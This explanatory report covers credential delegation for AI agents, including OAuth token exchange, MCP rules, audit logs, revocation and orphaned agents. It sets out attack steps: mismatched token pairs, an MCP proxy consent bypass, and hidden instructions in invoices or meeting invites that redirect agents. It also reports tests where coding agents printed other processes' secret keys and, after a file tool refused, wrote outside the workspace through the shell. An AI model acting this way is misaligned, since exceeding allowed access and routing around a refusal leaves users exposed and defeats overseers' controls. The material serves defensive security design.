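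Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, describes the attack as a mismatch between the two tokens in a request. A compromised agent might hold the finance director's token from one task and a payment agent's token from another. If it presents them together, the authorization server may validate each one and issue a signed token that identifies the payment agent as acting for the director, although she never delegated anything to it.

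The standard does not require a server to accept such a pair. A server that requires a matching "may_act" claim would reject it, unless the director's token happened to name the payment agent for some other purpose. The attack therefore works against servers that check each token separately without checking that the two belong together.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies OAuth to the connection between an agent and its tools. The *MCP server* offers the tools, and the *MCP client* is the agent or the application that runs it. An agent can also be an MCP server for other agents, so the finance agent might offer "summarise invoice" as a tool. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that the protocol's 28 July 2026 revision was still current in September.

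Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) sets out the rules of that revision:

- The client must state which server it wants a token for, so that the authorization server can bind the token to that server.
- The server must check that the authorization server issued the token for it, and reject any other token.
- If the server calls another service that requires a token, it needs a separate one from that service's authorization server, since it must not forward the client's.

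These rules address the problem of forwarded tokens in caller mode. If an attacker copies the assistant's token from the finance agent, the mail server and the invoice database should reject it because it names the finance agent as its audience. The attacker can still use it at the finance agent until it expires. The rules also require an authorization server that can bind a token to one audience, and not all servers can.

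MCP does not specify whose permissions the separate token should represent. The finance agent could get a token for the clerk through an exchange, or use its own service account. South noted in 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised how a server logs in to the services behind it, and that developers often built their own solutions. Two systems can therefore follow the rule against forwarding, one in caller mode and the other in target mode.

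Some MCP servers don't use these rules. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, authorization is optional, and servers that communicate with the client through a local process's standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment. Such a server may inherit its parent's keys, like a sub-agent that runs as a child process.

### Proxies that share one client ID

MCP has a separate confused deputy problem that involves the identity of programs, not users. A *client ID* is the name under which a program is registered with an authorization server. Some MCP servers are proxies that connect many clients to an outside service, such as a file store, using one fixed client ID for all of them. The service's authorization server therefore cannot distinguish between the clients.

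An attack on such a proxy can work as follows:

1. A user connects a legitimate client through the proxy. The file store asks whether she trusts the proxy, and remembers her consent.
2. An attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker persuades the user to open a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. The file store recognises the proxy's client ID and the user's earlier consent, so it skips the consent screen. It sends the proxy an *authorization code*, a short-lived string that a program can trade for a token.
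5. The proxy completes the login and sends an authorization code of its own to the attacker's address. The attacker trades it for a token that gives access to the user's files through the proxy.

Model Context Protocol requires the proxy to ask the user to approve each newly registered client before the proxy contacts the outside service. At step 3, she could then refuse a client she doesn't recognize. Binding tokens to one server does not prevent the attack, because the attacker's token is for the correct server and the correct user.

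The rule covers clients that register themselves automatically. South criticised this method because it creates clients with no link to an accountable developer. WorkOS reports that the July revision deprecates it in favour of a description that each client publishes at a web address. The description gives the proxy more information about who is asking, but the user's consent is still needed.

### Drafts for longer chains

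Several Internet-Drafts propose ways to fill the gaps in token exchange. These are working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF, and they expire after six months unless renewed. Sweeney reports that the OAuth working group added agents acting for users to its official remit in June 2026, and that several dozen individual drafts now deal with agent identity or delegation. An earlier draft, which would have named the agent when the user first gave consent, expired in February.

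Work on a related problem has gone further, and in 2026 the IETF approved identity chaining, a method that carries a user's identity from one organisation's authorization server to another's. As Sweeney points out, it does not limit what each agent along the way may do.

Four individual drafts would add such limits. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of each step to token exchange. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) and *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) let the resource check a whole chain without contacting the server that issued it. Sweeney's own draft has a server control every step.

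| Draft | Limits at each step | Signatures | Contact with a server | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Scope, with an optional detailed policy | Authorization server's, and preferably the delegating agent's | For each new token | 8 December 2026 |
| Asor | Scope, numerical and other limits, expiry, depth | One on every token | None to check a chain, except to update a revocation list | 7 March 2027 |
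| Hassan | Scope, conditions, expiry | One on every link | None to check a chain | 6 March 2027 |
| Sweeney | Operations, resources and other limits | Delegation server's, on a receipt for each step | For each new token and each call | 29 January 2027 |

The design by Liu and colleagues keeps the token's "act" claim and adds a list called "delegation_chain". Each entry records which agent delegated to which, when, and optionally under what limits. The authorization server must sign every entry, and the delegating agent should sign it too. With both signatures, a compromised authorization server cannot forge a step by itself, and an agent cannot later deny having delegated. Organisations may omit the agent's signature, but they then rely on the server alone.

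The authorization server can also pause an exchange and ask the user to approve it, for example when an agent delegates to an unfamiliar agent or the task involves a payment. The draft covers only linear chains and defers the case where two branches of a task lead to the same agent.

Asor specifies exactly what it means for one token to be narrower than another. A child token C is acceptable under its parent P only if:

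- every scope in C falls within a scope in P;
- every limit in P also appears in C and is at least as strict there;
- C expires no later than P;
- C does not allow a longer chain than P.

Suppose the finance agent has a token for payments of up to €5,000 and delegates one payment to a bank agent. The bank agent's token might have a limit of €1,200. If it had no limit, the payment service would reject the chain, because the token would permit payments of any amount.

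The payment service receives all the tokens in the chain and checks them in order:

1. It verifies every signature, starting from a root key that it already trusts.
2. It checks that each token contains the correct *hash*, or digital fingerprint, of its parent. An attacker therefore cannot attach a child token to a different, broader parent.
3. It checks the length of the chain, the narrowing rules and the expiry times.
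4. It checks that the agent making the request holds the secret key to which the last token is bound, so that a stolen copy of the token is useless by itself.
5. It consults its stored list of revoked tokens.
6. It compares the requested payment with the limits in the last token.

Hassan applies similar rules to chains that cross company boundaries. In the draft's example, a person's agent engages a second agent, which belongs to a company the person has no relationship with, and the second agent calls a car rental service. The rental service may want to know whether the customer's account has existed for at least a certain time. A trusted party can sign a yes-or-no answer without revealing the account's exact age. The rental service must check every link and reject the whole chain if any link breaks a rule.

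The two drafts differ on how to compare scopes. Asor allows a parent scope such as "invoices.*" to cover "invoices.read". Hassan requires an exact match, so the parent would have to list "invoices.read" explicitly. Exact matching is less convenient, but it prevents two services from interpreting the same pattern differently.

Other drafts concentrate on how a token represents the chain:

- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six formats, which range from disclosing every actor to disclosing only the current one. Their draft expires on 17 December 2026.
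- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common format for the actor across several types of token, in a version that expires on 1 November. A related draft adds signed receipts that record which server added each actor.
- *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* lets an agent create a narrower token without contacting a server, and restrict both the tools that the next agent may call and the arguments it may use.

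This narrowing does not cancel the parent token. After the finance agent delegates a €1,200 payment, it still holds its own token for payments of up to €5,000. Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for tokens at the end of a chain, along with secret keys and revocation lists. Hassan acknowledges the same problem but offers no solution in the draft.

Checking a chain offline also delays revocation. If the company revokes a token, a payment service with an old copy of the revocation list may keep accepting it. Sweeney avoids this delay by keeping the users' credentials on a delegation server. An agent sends each request to that server, which checks whether the delegation is still valid, calls the resource itself and returns only the response. The agent never holds the credential, so an attacker cannot steal it from the agent. Hidden text can still make the agent request an action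 that its delegation permits, and no agent can work while the server is down.

When revocation may arrive late, South suggests credentials that permit only a fixed number of operations. If the bank agent's token were valid for only one payment, an attacker who took over the agent after that payment could not use the token to make another, even if the payment service had not yet updated its revocation list.

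## What each mode leaves in the audit log, and who answers for the action

An *audit log* is a resource's record of the requests it received and how it responded. After an incident, investigators use it to work out what happened and who should explain it. A resource can record only the information it receives, so the names in the log depend largely on the credential the agent uses.

### One invoice read, three log entries

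Suppose the finance agent reads invoice 4471 for the clerk. The invoice database might record any of these lines, depending on the credential it receives:

```text
Caller mode   2026-10-07T12:01:30Z  read  invoice-4471  subject=clerk          accepted
Target mode   2026-10-07T12:01:30Z  read  invoice-4471  subject=finance-agent  accepted
Both named    2026-10-07T12:01:30Z  read  invoice-4471  subject=clerk          accepted
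              actor=finance-agent  earlier-actor=assistant
```

The last entry is based on a token with nested "act" claims. A flattened token would leave out the assistant. If the assistant had its own account, the caller-mode entry would name the assistant instead of the clerk.

| Question | Caller mode | Target mode | Both named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Apparently the clerk | Unknown | The clerk, through her assistant |
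| Which agent acted? | Unknown | The finance agent | The finance agent |
| Under whose permission? | The clerk's | The finance agent's | Depends on the database's rule |
| On what instruction? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The caller-mode entry is identical to the one the database would write if the clerk opened the invoice herself, so the investigator can't tell whether an agent was involved. The target-mode entry doesn't identify the employee who made the request. If several agents share one service account, it doesn't identify the agent either, as a commentary published by O'Reilly points out. The commentary's author is developing a competing kind of token, but the point follows from how service accounts work.

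Even the entry with both names does not show whose permissions the database checked, unless the database also logs the rule it applied.

Other logs can fill some of these gaps. In target mode, the finance agent's software can record which caller passed its entry check, and a shared request number can link that record to the database's log entry. Without such a number, the investigator has to match entries by time, which is unreliable when the agent serves several callers at once. Surapani and colleagues add that every log in the chain must still exist when somebody needs it.

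They use *attribution gap* for requests that have a valid credential but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They consider these more dangerous than requests with no credential, because they look legitimate. They also cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. That standard is demanding, since the 28% excludes organisations that could do this in most of their environments but not all.

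### Instructions that came from a document

Suppose invoice 4471 contains hidden text telling the agent to open invoice 4472, which comes from a competing supplier. The clerk and the finance agent both have permission to read it. The database records:

```text
2026-10-07T12:01:34Z  read  invoice-4472  subject=clerk  accepted
actor=finance-agent  earlier-actor=assistant
```

The chain is complete and every name in it is correct, but the clerk never asked for this invoice. The supplier who wrote the instruction does not appear because the supplier never held or passed on any authority. A legitimate comparison of the two invoices would produce an identical entry.

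Surapani and colleagues explain this by separating two graphs. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other records where information came from and where it went. An "act" claim covers only the first. PROV-DM, a standard vocabulary for recording the history of data, has terms for both. Its relation "actedOnBehalfOf" links an agent to the party it works for, and "wasDerivedFrom" links a piece of data to its source. However, a workflow that reads thousands of documents produces a very large graph that is slow to search.

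Their review gives an example of a log that does identify the document. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address.

1. The software around the model issues permission to read that week's calendar and nothing else.
2. The assistant reads the calendar. The software labels the text of the invitations as untrusted.
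3. The model proposes to look up the salary. The software refuses, because the task does not cover the personnel system and the request derives from untrusted text.
4. The model proposes to email the outside address. The software refuses this too.
5. The software writes a record of the decision, including the rule it applied and the labels on the text involved.
6. The user reviews the refusal and can confirm it or approve the action once.

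This is an illustration, not an experiment. Such labels can show that the model had read the invitation before it proposed the email, but not that the invitation caused the proposal. If an agent has read twenty invoices, any of them could have prompted the action. The instruction may also have come from an earlier session, if the agent saved text to long-term memory and used it days later. An investigator who looks only at the session in which the harm occurred would then miss the document that contained the instruction.

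Surapani and colleagues recommend logging, for each call, the task, the chain and scope of authority at that moment, the tool's inputs and outputs, the policy decision, and links to the information that led to the call. A log this detailed may hold health records or payroll data about people who never used the agent, which makes it a target for attackers, so they also recommend encrypting sensitive fields and restricting who may read them.

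An attacker who controls an agent might also try to erase the evidence. One defence is a *hash chain*, in which each log entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash in the next one. The chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written, so a compromised agent that writes its own log can still record a false reason for an action.

### What cloud logs record

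AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records the identity behind each request in a field called userIdentity. When an agent on AWS works under a role, this field names both the role and the *session* (one period of using that role), as in the sample entries in AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. Many people can use the same role, so its name alone may not identify a person.

Administrators can add a *source identity*, a short text that identifies the person or application using the role. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* describes the process, which could work like this for the clerk:

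1. An administrator writes a policy that requires a source identity and specifies which values a user may supply.
2. Software acting for the clerk requests the finance agent's role and gives "clerk" as the source identity.
3. AWS issues temporary credentials for the session.
4. CloudTrail records both the role and "clerk" for each action in that session.
5. If the software uses those credentials to take on another role, the source identity carries over. AWS refuses any attempt to replace it with a different one.

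This puts the clerk and the agent's role in the same entry. Because the value cannot change during a session, an agent that serves many people needs a separate session for each. The field holds at most 64 characters, which leaves little room for a list of intermediate agents.

AWS does not control what the text contains, so the entry is only as reliable as the policy in step 1. If the policy lets the finance agent's software supply any name, a compromised agent could give the finance director's name while working for the clerk. AWS's documentation shows a stricter policy that lets a user take on the role only if the source identity matches their user name.

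CloudTrail also omits the source identity when an AWS service carries out an action for a workforce user. This omission may matter for agents that AWS runs. Surapani and colleagues examined the documentation of one such platform, Amazon Bedrock Agents, where the Bedrock service takes on the agent's role. They found that the log can attribute every call to the role but leaves out the person behind the request.

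CloudTrail also has an "onBehalfOf" field, which identifies a user who logged in through AWS's own workforce directory. Another field, "invokedByDelegate", appears when an outside company uses temporary access that a customer has granted. In AWS's example, the entry names a role called Alice in the customer's account and gives the outside company's account number. The field shows the customer which company acted, but not which agent or employee inside that company.

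Google Cloud records both parties when one identity uses another's permissions. In an example from its *Example logs for service accounts*, a user creates a short-lived credential for a service account and uses it to set up a message channel. The log entry lists the service account as the main identity, and a nested field called serviceAccountDelegationInfo contains the user's address.

The nested field contains the identity that created the credential, which may not be the person who wanted the work done. If the finance agent's server creates the credential under its own identity, the field will contain the server's identity, not the clerk's. Creating the credential also produces its own log entry, but only if an administrator has enabled an additional type of logging.

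If an operator instead attaches a service account to the machine that runs an agent, the agent's software uses that account automatically. The log of the machine's creation records who set it up, but that person may be an engineer who left months before the clerk made her request.

Some of Google's own services add a fuller record, serviceDelegationHistory, which lists the person who created a job, the service that ran it and the job's number, so an investigator can trace a delayed action to its origin. Google Cloud sometimes removes the main identity's email address from audit logs for privacy.

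### Block's reasons for keeping both names

Block, a financial technology company, built a system that identifies both the user and the software acting for her. *Who's Asking?* explains why the company rejected the two simpler arrangements. A shared agent with its own account would let every employee use that account's permissions, the usual danger of target mode. If the agent used only the employee's identity, other services could not treat it differently from her. For instance, Block might want to let an engineer read certain monitoring data without letting an agent send that data to an outside model provider.

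Suppose an engineer asks an agent to investigate a fault, and the work will continue after her login session ends:

1. Block's security boundary issues a short-lived signed token that identifies the engineer.
2. The agent's software exchanges it for a token that names her as the subject and the software as the actor.
3. The exchange checks a register of *consents*, which records the permissions she has agreed to delegate to this software.
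4. The agent calls a service with the new token.
5. A central component looks up her current permissions and the consents, and calculates which permissions appear in both.
6. The service applies its own rules and accepts or refuses the request.

If U is the set of permissions the engineer holds at that moment, and D is the set she has agreed to delegate to this software, then:

delegated permissions = U ∩ D

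If the consent record is missing, D is empty and the agent gets no permissions. Unlike an intersection of C and T, the formula has no separate set of permissions for the agent. Block instead restricts which permissions users may delegate to each kind of software.

The actor in the token is the program that runs the task, not the language model. For requests that finish quickly, the system forwards only the engineer's token. The exchange at step 2 adds the actor's name and the consent check. Block is still extending the system to more of its software and gives no figures on how well the design has worked, but its account shows that a company can use the existing token exchange standard to put both names in its internal tokens.

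### Who has to explain the action

In caller mode, the log records the action under the clerk's name. If the finance agent opens invoice 4472, the investigator will go to her first, and she may not know the agent opened it. She needs a record from her assistant or the finance agent to show that she asked for something else.

In target mode, the log identifies the finance agent, so the agent's owner has to explain the read. The owner chose which callers the agent would serve and what it would do for them. If the agent's software kept no record of its callers, the owner can't show that anybody else requested the action.

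When the log names both parties, the investigator can check both parties' records, but each set holds only part of the evidence. The assistant's records show what the clerk requested, and the finance agent's records show what it received and what it did in response. If the assistant changed the request before passing it on, the investigator can find the change only by comparing the two.

Responsibility can also follow the chain of delegation. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, gives an example in which Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol, and Carol to Dave. If Dave misuses the access, Alice holds Bob responsible, Bob holds Carol responsible, and Carol holds Dave responsible. Alice does not need to know who Dave is, only that the request came through the permission she gave Bob.

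Ordinary logs often don't record who asked for an action. In another example, Bob asks Alice to give Carol access to a file. The log records that Alice changed the permissions, but not that Bob asked her to. If Carol misuses the file and Alice doesn't know her, Alice has nobody to hold responsible.

A rule against further delegation can make the audit log less complete. If Bob isn't allowed to delegate to a program he needs, he might give it his password or pass its requests on under his name. Either way, the log shows Bob and omits the program. Bucci and colleagues therefore think systems should permit delegation and record it.

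They also argue that an agent can never be the responsible party, because it may exist for only seconds and nobody can punish it. Responsibility might instead fall on the person who gave the task, the agent's developer or the model's provider. But they doubt it's fair to blame the person who gave the task if the request was harmless and the agent caused harm while carrying it out.

### What a log proves and who is liable

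*Non-repudiation* means that a party cannot credibly deny having authorised or performed an action. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two levels of it. The first is proof that somebody with a particular key approved a delegation, which a signature can provide. The second is proof that a person understood and intended the resulting action, which is an open problem because a model turned the approved goal into that action. In the invoice example, a signed chain could prove that someone using the clerk's login authorised her assistant, but not that she wanted invoice 4472 opened.

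The log therefore provides evidence about liability, but its subject and actor fields don't determine who is liable. A company may decide that employees answer for everything done under their login, or that an agent's owner answers for everything the agent does. A contract may assign the loss to the agent's supplier. Surapani and colleagues consider it unresolved whose records should count, and how much each company must keep, when several companies take part in a chain.

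Some legal duties apply regardless of the credential mode. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime and to let people oversee and interrupt them. Agents used in areas such as employment, education or healthcare may count as high-risk, depending on their purpose. An agent that only summarises invoices probably would not. The Act requires traceability but does not prescribe a token format or a way of delegating. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

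### What stops when access ends

When somebody leaves the company or an agent misbehaves, an administrator has to end the agent's access. The effect depends on whose credential the agent holds:

| Event | Caller mode | Target mode | Both named |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company disables the clerk's account | Access ends once resources stop accepting her credential | Access continues | Access ends at the next request if the resource checks her permissions, otherwise when the token expires |
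| The company disables the finance agent's account | Access continues with the clerk's credential | Access ends once resources stop accepting the agent's credential | Access ends at the next request if the resource checks the agent's permissions, otherwise when the token expires |
| The assistant stops but the finance agent keeps running | Access continues until the clerk's credential expires | Access continues | Access continues until the token expires |

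Caller mode makes it hard to revoke only the agent's access. Bucci and colleagues compare sharing a credential to telling a friend your secret code for a nightclub. The club can't tell which of you used it, and you can't exclude your friend without changing your own code. If the finance agent holds a copy of the clerk's token, the company has to revoke that token to stop the agent, which may also log the clerk out. Bucci and colleagues count an arrangement as delegation only if somebody can revoke the recipient's access separately and trace its use to the recipient in the log.

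Block's system meets the revocation condition by keeping consent separate from the user's permissions. The engineer can withdraw her consent for one program without affecting her own work. If she loses a permission, the agent loses it too, because the calculation at step 5 uses her current permissions. The system also repeats both checks before it renews a token.

Ending an agent's access does not take back what it has already obtained. The finance agent may still have the invoice in its context after its token stops working. Surapani and colleagues list cached data, pending calls and running sub-agents as unsolved problems for revocation. They also point out that a token can remain valid after the task has changed too much for the original permission to make sense.

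### Orphaned agents

An *orphaned* agent keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped. Similarly, when a Unix process ends, its child can continue under the same account, and the operating system assigns it a new parent. An orphaned sub-agent may therefore still have every credential it inherited, with no program left that has a record of its task.

An agent started by another agent can be difficult to identify from the log. Bucci and colleagues describe a task that runs once an hour and starts a new agent each time. If all these agents share one name, an investigator can't tell from the log which of them is still running. If each has its own name, the investigator still needs a record of who started it, and the parent agent that could have supplied one may be gone. An operator can limit the problem by having software outside the agents record every start and stop, and by giving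 each child agent a token that expires soon after its task should end.

Whether anyone can stop an orphan also depends on who controls the machine it runs on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings:

- Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. It can revoke an orphan's credentials and also shut down the process.
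- Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. A company can refuse an orphan's requests to its own resources, but it may need the other organisation to stop the process.
- In *open environments*, agents run on public infrastructure with no central authority. A company may be unable to find out who operates an orphan, let alone have it shut down.

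Under the framework, controls generally become harder for the deploying organisation to apply with each successive setting. A company therefore should not rely on being able to shut down somebody else's orphaned agent. It can set an expiry date on every credential it issues to outside agents, since its own resources can enforce that date without outside help.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up these problems in February 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. Their draft asks for advice on several matters that affect the log:

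- how agents can record their actions and intent in a form that nobody can secretly alter;
- how to connect an agent's action to the person who authorised it;
- how to handle delegation when an agent acts on somebody's behalf;
- how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys;
- whether an agent's identifying details should be permanent or last only for a task.

The project would also track where prompts and other input data came from, information missing from the entry for invoice 4472. One standard under consideration is SCIM, which organisations already use to create and remove accounts across many systems. It could help an administrator remove a disabled agent's identity everywhere at once, although it does not authenticate agents or authorise their actions.

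Surapani and colleagues write that NIST calls for tamper-resistant logging, but the NIST draft only asks how to achieve it and does not require it. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible for the project, has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It eventually intends to produce a practice guide with working examples. The initial project covers agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not address an orphan started by an unknown outside party.

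## What happens when nobody chooses: defaults in agent frameworks and databases

Software that runs a target agent has to attach some credential to the agent's requests. If nobody has chosen whose credential to use, the software uses a *default*, the value that applies when a setting is missing. For decades, databases have offered a choice between the caller's and the owner's permissions, and their manuals document the default.

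### Definer's and invoker's rights

A *stored routine* is named code that a database stores for users to run. Its *definer* is the account that owns it, usually the one that created it, and its *invoker* is whoever runs it. The database checks the routine's commands against the definer's permissions under *definer's rights* (target mode) and against the invoker's permissions under *invoker's rights* (caller mode).

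MySQL's *Stored Object Access Control* illustrates the difference with two procedures that each add one to a counter in a table. Both name an administrator as their definer, and they differ only in whether they run with the definer's or the invoker's rights. Anyone with permission to run the definer's-rights version can increase the counter, even without permission to change the table. The invoker's-rights version fails for users who can't change the table themselves.

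If a developer doesn't specify whose rights a stored routine runs with, the result depends on the database. The defaults appear in MySQL's manual, PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION*, Oracle's *Invoker's Rights and Definer's Rights (AUTHID Property)* and Snowflake's *Understanding caller’s rights and owner’s rights stored procedures*.

| Database | Default | Equivalent mode | Advice in the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
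| PostgreSQL | Invoker's rights | Caller | Take care when writing definer's-rights functions |
| MySQL | Definer's rights | Target | Use invoker's rights when possible |
| Oracle | Definer's rights | Target | Invoker's rights are "the preferred usage" |
| Snowflake | Owner's rights (its name for definer's rights) | Target | Choose according to the task |

Microsoft's SQL Server uses the caller's permissions by default for everything except queues.

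MySQL and Oracle both run stored routines with the definer's permissions by default, but recommend using the invoker's instead. Oracle says it keeps its default for backward compatibility. Some existing routines rely on the definer's permissions, so changing the default could make them fail for users who lack those permissions.

If a developer doesn't name a definer, MySQL uses the developer's own account, which makes the first default riskier. An administrator who omits both settings creates a routine that runs with administrator permissions for anyone allowed to call it, much like a Copilot Studio agent that runs on its maker's credentials. MySQL recommends naming an account that has only the permissions the routine needs.

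Definer's rights also cause a problem when the definer's account is deleted. If somebody later creates an account with the same name for another purpose, the new account becomes the routine's definer. MySQL therefore normally refuses to delete an account that is the definer of any routine. An agent platform could make the same check before letting an administrator delete the account of somebody who has built agents.

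By default, a PostgreSQL function runs with the caller's permissions (invoker's rights), and every user can run a new function. These defaults are safe together because callers gain no permissions by running the function. But if a developer switches it to definer's rights and forgets to restrict who may run it, every user can run it with the definer's permissions. PostgreSQL's documentation recommends creating the function and restricting access to it in a single transaction, so that it is never open to everyone.

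### A password check that reads the wrong table

PostgreSQL's manual demonstrates a less obvious failure with a function called check_password, which compares a password with the one stored in a table called pwds. The table belongs to a schema (a named group of tables, similar to a folder) called admin. The function has definer's rights, so users can check a password without being able to read the table.

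The function's code refers to "pwds" without naming the schema. The database therefore looks through a list of schemas, called the *search path*, and uses the first table with that name. An attacker could exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker creates a temporary table called pwds, which any user can normally do, and makes it readable to the function.
2. The attacker adds somebody's user name to this table, with a password of the attacker's choice.
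3. The attacker calls check_password with that user name and password.
4. The database searches the schema for temporary tables first, so the function reads the attacker's table and reports that the password is correct.

The repair is one line in the function's definition, which fixes the search path while the function runs:

```sql
SET search_path = admin, pg_temp
```

The function now searches the admin schema first and pg_temp, the schema for temporary tables, last. Listing only admin would not help, because the database searches pg_temp first unless the path gives it another position.

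In Hardy's story, the attacker supplied a file name and the compiler used its own authority to write to that file. Here the function supplies the table name, and the attacker changes which table that name refers to. Checking the caller's input would not reveal the attack, because a user name and a password are what the function expects. A target agent would have the same weakness if it inherited its caller's environment variables and one of them set the location of the approvals database. Its entry check could then read approvals written by the attacker.

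If the attacker can create functions in a schema on the path, they may be able to replace a function that the routine calls, and the replacement would run with the definer's permissions. In *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL*, the PostgreSQL consultancy CYBERTEC describes an attack on a definer's-rights function to show that the manual's warning is serious.

Invoker's rights are dangerous when the invoker has more permissions than the routine's author. If an administrator runs a junior employee's routine, the code can do anything the administrator can, including giving the employee more permissions. Before an invoker's-rights routine starts, Oracle checks that the routine's owner has permission to use the invoker's privileges, and stops with an error if not. A user can weaken this check by giving that permission to everyone at once. The check also considers only who owns the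 code, so it would not stop an agent from following instructions in a document.

### Options between the two modes

Snowflake's procedures cannot run with both the caller's and the owner's rights, but a caller can pass an owner's-rights procedure a *reference* to a table. The procedure then uses the caller's rights for that table and the owner's rights for everything else. This resembles Hardy's capabilities, since the caller provides the permission along with the name. Snowflake's *Restricted caller's rights* describes another option, a form of intersection in which a procedure gets only the caller permissions that an administrator has listed.

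Oracle lets a developer attach roles to a routine, which then runs with the union of those roles' permissions and the invoker's, but the developer can keep the added permissions small. For example, the roles could add only the right to write to a statistics file, which is all Hardy's compiler needed.

In Snowflake, a caller's-rights procedure behaves as an owner's-rights procedure if any procedure anywhere above it in the call chain uses owner's rights. A developer therefore can't tell which rights apply by reading that procedure alone.

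Chains of agents have a similar problem, because caller mode limits an agent only to its immediate caller's permissions. If the finance agent runs in target mode, a child agent that inherits its credentials can also read payroll.

### What coding agents pass to their children

Documentation may not show what a child agent can do in practice, so *Ring-0 by Default* tested three command-line coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code 2.1.289, OpenAI's Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Google's Gemini CLI 0.62.0. It tested each agent in three permission modes, which it calls "default", "edits" and "bypass", and ran each of the nine combinations five times.

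The researchers tested whether a child agent could write a file outside its *workspace*, the folder it was supposed to work in. Every run started in a new container without internet access, and all three products used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. The researchers inspected the container afterwards instead of relying on what the agent reported.

In all 45 runs, the child could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could, so children inherited restrictions as well as permissions. The researchers claim only that they saw no exceptions, because five matching runs are still compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, according to their 95% confidence interval. They also tested only one action, so the result doesn't establish that children inherit every permission.

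Another test in the same paper found that, under all three products, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including secret keys. When asked to read such a key, Claude Code printed it in four runs out of five and Codex CLI in all five. Gemini CLI hid the key before printing the result, but this came from the model's behaviour, not from any barrier in the software. A child process started without any keys may therefore still be able to read its parent's keys if both run under the same account.

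*AuthorityLens* covers more actions, assessing Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI against a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file. An agent scores 1 for each outcome it can bring about alone, 0.5 for each that needs one other party, such as a user who approves the action, and 0 for each it cannot contribute to. The agent's authority score is its average over all 599 outcomes.

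| Product and setting | Main agent | Child agents |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Codex, full access | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 0.527 | Generalist 0.527, Investigator 0.115, CLI Help 0.000 |

Most child agents have the same score as the main agent. The researchers call this *authority replication*, because a new agent can do the same things without anyone else's approval. Each copy is one more agent that hostile text could mislead. The exceptions are two specialised agents in Gemini CLI, Investigator and CLI Help, which have less authority than their parent.

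In OpenCode, a child agent inherits only its parent's prohibitions, so its other permissions depend on its own definition. *Harness Engineering* found that OpenCode can have a language model write this definition. The model supplies a name, instructions and a description of when to use the agent, but no permissions, so somebody has to add those separately or accept the defaults.

The two papers conflict on OpenCode's Plan agent, which prepares work and may use the file-editing tool only on its own plans. According to *Harness Engineering*, its child agents should inherit that restriction. *AuthorityLens* reports that the Plan agent can delegate to agents that edit files with the tool. The papers may describe different versions of OpenCode.

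The disagreement matters little in practice, because even a child that inherits the Plan agent's tool ban can change the same files with shell commands, as can the Plan agent itself. *AuthorityLens* found that the Plan agent and the less restricted Build agent can produce the same 537 outcomes without the user's participation. *Ring-0 by Default* reports a similar gap in Gemini CLI, whose file tool refuses to write outside the workspace. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell instead, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had refused.

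### Frameworks that leave the choice to the developer's code

Developers also build their own systems of agents with programming libraries. Dantuluri and Sundi examined the default behaviour of three such libraries, LangGraph 1.2.10, CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, along with the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules of July 2026. They asked whether the defaults prevent four kinds of attack:

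| Framework | Misled agent misuses its authority | Attacker reuses a stolen token | Misled agent exceeds its task | Attacker controls a sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | No | No | No | No |
| CrewAI | No | No | No | No |
| AutoGen | No | No | No | No |
| Model Context Protocol | No | Partly | No | No |

Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, using a script in place of a model, so their test showed whether LangGraph would block a forbidden call, not whether a model would make one. They read the relevant code for CrewAI and AutoGen, and the specification for the protocol. They also cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which found that neither LangGraph nor the two other products it covered checked each call's actual arguments against the caller's authority by default.

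The table shows that developers using these three libraries have to provide the access controls themselves. It does not show that the libraries are defective, since none of them is presented as controlling access. A tool in these libraries uses whatever credential the developer's code gives it. If a program holds one key to the invoice database, every agent whose tools use that key gets the same access, even if the developer never thought of this as a choice between modes.

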